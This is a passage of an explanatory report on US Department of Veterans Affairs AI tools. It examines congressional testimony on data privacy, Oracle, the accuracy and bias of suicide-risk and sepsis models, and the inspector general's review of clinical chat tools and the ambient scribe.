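In September 2025, Barrett asked how VA made sure that vendors obeyed the ban on secondary use, meaning use beyond the contracted purpose. Worthington told the committee that AI systems needed the usual authority to operate. When a vendor helped VA train a model, the agreement limited the use of protected health information to that project, and the work often took place in VA-controlled environments. VA usually got large language models, which generate text, through big cloud companies. It used versions in a separate, secured environment, and the vendor had to attest that it met VA's security requirements.

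Keeping data on systems that VA controls protects it better than a contractual promise does, because vendors have fewer chances to copy it. But Barrett had asked about enforcement, and Worthington mostly described checks made before a system goes into use. He did not mention later audits of what vendors did with the data, or new penalties of the kind Self had wanted.

VA has identified securing sensitive data as one of its AI challenges (GAO, 2025), and Harris testified that the department had reported needing more privacy officers. In a joint bulletin, NAII and the Office of Information and Technology said generative AI brought "new risks and unknown consequences" for veterans' privacy and safety, according to *VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns*.

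At the end of the hearing, Barrett asked whether VA deleted the scribe's recordings after transcription. Worthington said VA had procedures and had "got that accounted for", but he did not have the details and offered to send them. The printed hearing contains no written answer. A patient deciding whether to opt in needs to know how long VA or its vendor will keep the recording, because it can include remarks that never reach the clinical note.

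### Access by government staff

Budzinski was also concerned about access from inside the department. She cited reports that certain employees had been able to access VA data sets and systems that may have been used for AI-related work, and she asked Worthington about six people linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Worthington had come across several of them and believed they were VA employees, but he said they had sometimes also been introduced as part of DOGE.

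He did not know whether any of them had opened patients' medical records or other identifiable data. Budzinski asked whether they had ever asked him, or anyone he knew, to duplicate data sets. He said they had not asked him, but did not answer for anyone else. When she asked him to commit that no veteran's data had left VA, he said that, as far as he understood, all VA employees followed the department's security procedures.

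That was not the commitment she had requested. Worthington may not have known, and access logs would be better evidence than his recollection. It is unconfirmed whether VA later answered Takano's June 2025 letter on the subject.

### Oracle and veterans' data

On November 19, 2026, the full committee questioned two executives of Oracle, which supplies the electronic health record system that VA is installing in its hospitals. *A 'signal' to government contractors* (Will, 2026) reported that members accused the company of wanting veterans' health data to train its AI. Seema Verma, an executive vice president, denied this, saying, "We have zero access to the data of the veterans." She added that Oracle did not use the data for any purpose and that only VA used it, to deliver care.

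Budzinski said Oracle's sales team had been trying to add the company's commercial privacy terms, which she said "would virtually allow you to own this data". Takano said VA had told Congress of a "long and feisty" discussion with Oracle about the use of veterans' data. The executives said they were not aware of any such discussion. Takano warned that the deal could lead to the largest commercial exploitation of veterans' data ever.

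Verma's denial was about what Oracle does now, while Budzinski was describing rights it might acquire. Both could be right, because Oracle could have no access to the data today and still be negotiating for it. What Oracle may do later depends on the terms VA accepts. If Oracle broke those terms, VA would find it hard to punish the company by canceling the contract, because VA hospitals would still need a working health record.

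## Safety and bias in clinical AI

In February 2024, Miller-Meeks told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs about a sepsis tool that raised too many alarms and still missed most of the patients it was meant to find. She said such errors compromised patient safety as well as efficiency. She did not name the tool, but her figures match a 2021 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, in which Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a model sold by the health record software company Epic at the University of Michigan's hospital.

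### False alarms and missed cases

About 7 percent of the hospital stays in that study involved sepsis. With alerts for 18 percent of patients and 67 percent of cases missed, 1,000 stays would work out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. A doctor who checks every alert can dismiss the 157 false alarms, though this takes time. No alert prompts the doctor to look again at the 47 patients the software missed. The doctor may still find them by other means, unless the lack of an alert is falsely reassuring.

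VA had accuracy figures for some of its AI tools. When Rosendale asked in February 2024 whether VA could show that AI analyzed tests more accurately than a doctor's eye, Clancy said, "We do not have that information." Her answer was too broad, because Worthington's written statement to the committee seventeen days earlier had cited a study in which GI Genius, the colonoscopy software, halved the number of missed polyps.

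In September 2025, Worthington said that such devices had raised detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, by 21 percent. He also said they were reducing late-stage cancer and deaths, but gave no figures for either. Finding more adenomas should prevent some cancers, though it takes years of follow-up to show how many.

### Software that looks for suicide risk

In January 2024, Rosendale asked for similar figures about the software that searches clinical notes for signs of suicide risk. He wanted to know how prone it was to false positives and what level of accuracy VA considered acceptable. He feared that a mistaken flag could lead to limits on a veteran's freedoms, including gun ownership. Alterovitz agreed that these concerns needed attention and said a human always looked at the results, but he gave neither an error rate nor a minimum standard for accuracy. Rosendale pointed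 out that a human also writes the notes, so the software starts from a subjective account.

False positives are hard to avoid because suicide is rare, even among patients at raised risk. Suppose 40 of 100,000 patients would die by suicide within a year, and a tool flagged half of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 20 people who would die and about 1,000 who would not. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call from a clinician, but not if it leads to a loss of rights. Alterovitz did not say what a flag could lead to after the human review.

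REACH VET uses health record data to estimate which veterans in VA care are at the highest risk of suicide, and each month it flags roughly the top 0.1 percent at each facility. A clinician then reviews the veteran's care and decides whether to get in touch. VA also has a model that scans veterans' comments about its services. Most comments concern things like slow parking, but the model picks out those suggesting that the writer may be in danger or homeless, and a professional reads them.

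Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs in September 2025 that REACH VET had identified over 130,000 veterans since 2017, improved outpatient care and reduced suicide attempts. The 130,000 figure includes everyone the model flagged, whether or not the program helped them. The best published evidence on the program's effects is a 2021 study in JAMA Network Open by John McCarthy and colleagues, who compared veterans flagged in its first two years with similar high-risk veterans from before it began. They adjusted for trends among patients just below the cutoff. Flagged veterans kept more outpatient appointments and had fewer mental health admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts. The study found no difference in deaths from suicide or from all causes.

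VA's claim about attempts therefore has support. Clancy went further in February 2024 and said that VA had also seen deaths from all causes fall, although she conceded it was hard to say how many of those deaths were connected with suicide. McCarthy's results do not support crediting the program with fewer deaths.

About 93 percent of the people in that study were men, so a model could serve women badly and still do well overall. In 2024 The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that REACH VET's original variables gave extra weight to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women. The variables also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, two important risk factors for women. The updated version reportedly includes both. Carey told the committee only that VA had recently updated the model to keep it performing well at finding the veterans at highest risk, and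 nobody asked him how well it worked for women.

### Testing for bias

Cherfilus-McCormick raised bias at both of her subcommittee's hearings. In January 2024 she asked how VA was preventing AI from limiting minority veterans' access to care. Worthington said the key was to understand a model's training data and outputs, and that reviewers assessed bias under the Trustworthy AI framework. She then asked how VA made up for gaps in its data, since it had historically struggled to record veterans' race, ethnicity and LGBT+ identities. Worthington said he might have to answer part of that question later, for the record. He added that veterans differ from the general population, so researchers building models on VA data have to keep its limits in mind.

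That did not answer her question, and the printed hearing has no written reply. The answer matters because VA cannot compare a tool's error rates across groups if it does not know which patients belong to them. Tews suggested using only the data a task needs and separating the rest. This protects privacy, but reviewers would still need the demographic data to check the results.

When Cherfilus-McCormick returned to the subject in September 2025, Worthington was more specific. He said high-impact tools had to be tested before deployment to make sure they performed well across demographic groups, and then monitored. She asked how VA was doing this, and he said the owners of the use cases had committed to meeting the standards, but he described no test and gave no results. She then asked Harris, who talked mostly about a separate problem, the need for more privacy officers.

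Ghassemi said that removing bias was possible but that each data set needed its own approach. Researchers often use records from Boston hospitals for this work, but success with those records would not prove that a tool was fair to VA's patients. Budzinski worried that the administration's limits on what data could appear in research data sets or medical files would make VA's tools less effective. Worthington said the effect would depend on the case.

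Inconsistent records can cause errors too. Cherfilus-McCormick pointed out in 2024 that most of VA's health data did not follow standard definitions, a problem that its move to a new electronic record system had exposed. Worthington expected AI tools to need a lot of testing with both the old and new systems. He did not know how the variation in records affected the tools' output.

### Who makes the decision

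Rosendale's project on genetics and surgery raised problems of both bias and responsibility. He asked Alterovitz what a surgeon's responsibility would be if AI advised against an operation because of a veteran's genes. Alterovitz said that different parts of the genome might matter in different demographic groups, and that researchers would have to work out how to measure surgical outcomes in different settings. These were good reasons to be cautious about the prediction, but he did not say what the surgeon should do with it.

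Such an error could also be hard to discover. The outcome of an operation performed against the software's advice gives some evidence of whether the advice was sound, but if the surgeon follows the advice and cancels, nobody finds out how the operation would have gone.

In February 2024, Representative Gregory Murphy of North Carolina, a urologist, asked who would be liable if software said a doctor "should" do something, the doctor disagreed, and the patient was harmed. Clancy replied, without addressing liability, that many physicians preferred the term "augmented intelligence" and that keeping a human involved was important. She said VA was researching how to predict which prostate cancers would become aggressive, but did not know enough to tell doctors what they should do.

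In September 2025, Budzinski asked Carey to commit that VA would never use AI, including chatbots, in place of frontline staff in a mental health crisis. Carey answered that he knew of no current plans to use AI instead of providers for treatment, and that he had taken part in many conversations to keep it that way. This was not the commitment about future use that Budzinski had requested, though an acting director may not have had the authority to make one.

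Carey said that VA clinicians controlled the care veterans received and that veterans were also screened regularly, so their care did not depend on an AI flag alone. Regular screening is an important safeguard because it can catch people the model misses, which a review of flagged cases cannot do.

Budzinski also asked how VA would measure the accuracy of its tools. Worthington said that VA would have a record of each use and its owner, so that VHA staff could follow up regularly. He thought the health system was "particularly well designed to monitor for those sorts of things" because it already monitored care that did not involve AI. Four weeks later, inspectors began a review that tested this claim.

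### The inspector general's review

The Office of Inspector General opened its review of generative AI chat tools on October 14, 2025. It interviewed leaders in VHA and the Office of Information and Technology and examined policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. The review paused for about three weeks during a government shutdown. The office was concerned enough to publish an early warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on January 15, and the full report followed on June 11.

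VA provides two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that staff may use with patient information. A clinician can paste in clinical information, ask for a draft note or a summary, and copy the result into the patient's record. In January, VA OIG warned that the output could contain mistakes or omissions that affected diagnosis and treatment, and that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. Inspectors heard that NAII had just three staff and worked only informally with the Chief AI Officer.

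Neither office had coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety before giving clinicians the chat tools. The center's AI lead told the VA Office of Inspector General about a single meeting with the Digital Health Office on AI, and said that attempts to make contact had not led to a joint working group. Inspectors also found that VHA offices and field staff could develop or acquire AI without formal approval from NAII or the Chief AI Officer. This is hard to reconcile with Worthington's assurance that VA reviewed every use case at department level, unless the review happened only after local staff had chosen a tool.

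VA could not measure how often clinicians used the chat tools for patient care, so inspectors examined an application in which staff shared prompts, the instructions they give to the software. Of the 135 prompts, 79 (59 percent) were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so that percentage may not apply to all use. The prompts do show that clinicians were using general-purpose tools for much the same work as the ambient scribe, without the scribe's safeguards.

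To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cited a 2025 study in which Elham Asgari and colleagues examined AI-written clinical notes. The notes contained invented content at a rate of 1.5 percent, and 44 percent of those errors were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The software also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. That comes to six or seven serious fabrications and about six major omissions per 1,000 sentences. The study did not test VA's tools, whose error rates could be higher or lower.

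The inspectors did not measure errors in VA's own notes, and they reported no case of a patient coming to harm. They searched VHA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI and staff could not tell afterwards which notes AI had helped to write. Staff might therefore record an incident by its result, such as a wrong dose, without connecting it to a chat tool. Worthington's confidence in existing monitoring was misplaced, at least for these tools.

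### VA's defense and its plans

VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used the tools. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text instead of finding existing pages. After the January warning, a VA official told reporters that "clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that staff made all decisions about care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*.

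VA could therefore argue that a chat tool is never the "principal basis" for a decision and so is not high-impact. But VA classified the scribe as high-impact, even though clinicians also have the final word on the notes it drafts. Treating the two differently would make more sense if VA had not allowed chat tools in clinical work, but NAII and the Chief AI Officer's team ran training on using them for that work.

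The inspector general made three recommendations, and VA set April 2027 as the target for completing all of them.

| Recommendation | VA's response | VA's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Define permitted clinical uses of chat tools, oversight duties and ways to reduce risk | Agreed in principle | Guidance on testing, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use |
| Evaluate whether the chat tools need safeguards like the scribe's | Agreed | Guidance on quality checks before and during clinical use |
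| Add AI risks to patient safety programs and train staff to report them | Agreed | Educational material and an update to the reporting systems |

The VA Office of Inspector General still listed all three as open in early July 2026. By then, VA had given the patient safety center a seat on VHA's AI Assessment Subcommittee, and the center had supplied safety information for upcoming AI products. The center was also working to add an AI category to the reporting system, which VHA shares with the Defense Department. It had first asked for the category in 2025 but did not get a decision.

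VA did not commit to classifying the chat tools as high-impact. It also did not specifically promise to label notes written with AI, although its planned guidance is to cover "transparency mechanisms". A new reporting category will be of limited use if the person filing a report cannot tell that AI was involved. The tools are also changing. Neither could search the web during the review, but VHA has since said that Copilot Chat can.

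### The ambient scribe

VA took more care with the scribe. In February 2024, Clancy said that VA would test competing products at its simulation center in Orlando to see how they fit into clinicians' work. VA classified the scribe as rights- and safety-impacting in 2024 and as high-impact in 2025, so the tool had to meet the minimum safeguards.

In September 2025, Budzinski asked what would count as success in the coming pilot at ten sites. Carey listed tests of user acceptance, veterans' views of the tool, their trust in their care, and the tool's overall performance. He said VA was also measuring the burden on clinicians. When she asked for the targets, he offered to supply the details for the record, but the printed hearing does not include them. He did not mention a maximum error rate for the notes.

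Worthington added that 73 percent of users surveyed said they could spend more time using their professional skills, and 68 percent reported greater job satisfaction. Those figures were for VA's general chat tool, not the scribe. Budzinski worried that clinicians would have to explain the scribe to patients, check its accuracy and report its faults, which would use up some of the time it saved. Carey said VA had involved clinicians in the design from the start and was still discussing with them how to balance those demands.

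A year later, Robles reported that the pilots had succeeded and that VA would expand the scribe gradually. It is unconfirmed whether VA has published error rates or figures for time saved in the pilots. According to *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026), VA selected the company Abridge in September 2026 to supply scribe software for both its old and new health record systems. VA will need to check the notes in each system, because a tool that works well with one may lose or misplace information in the other.
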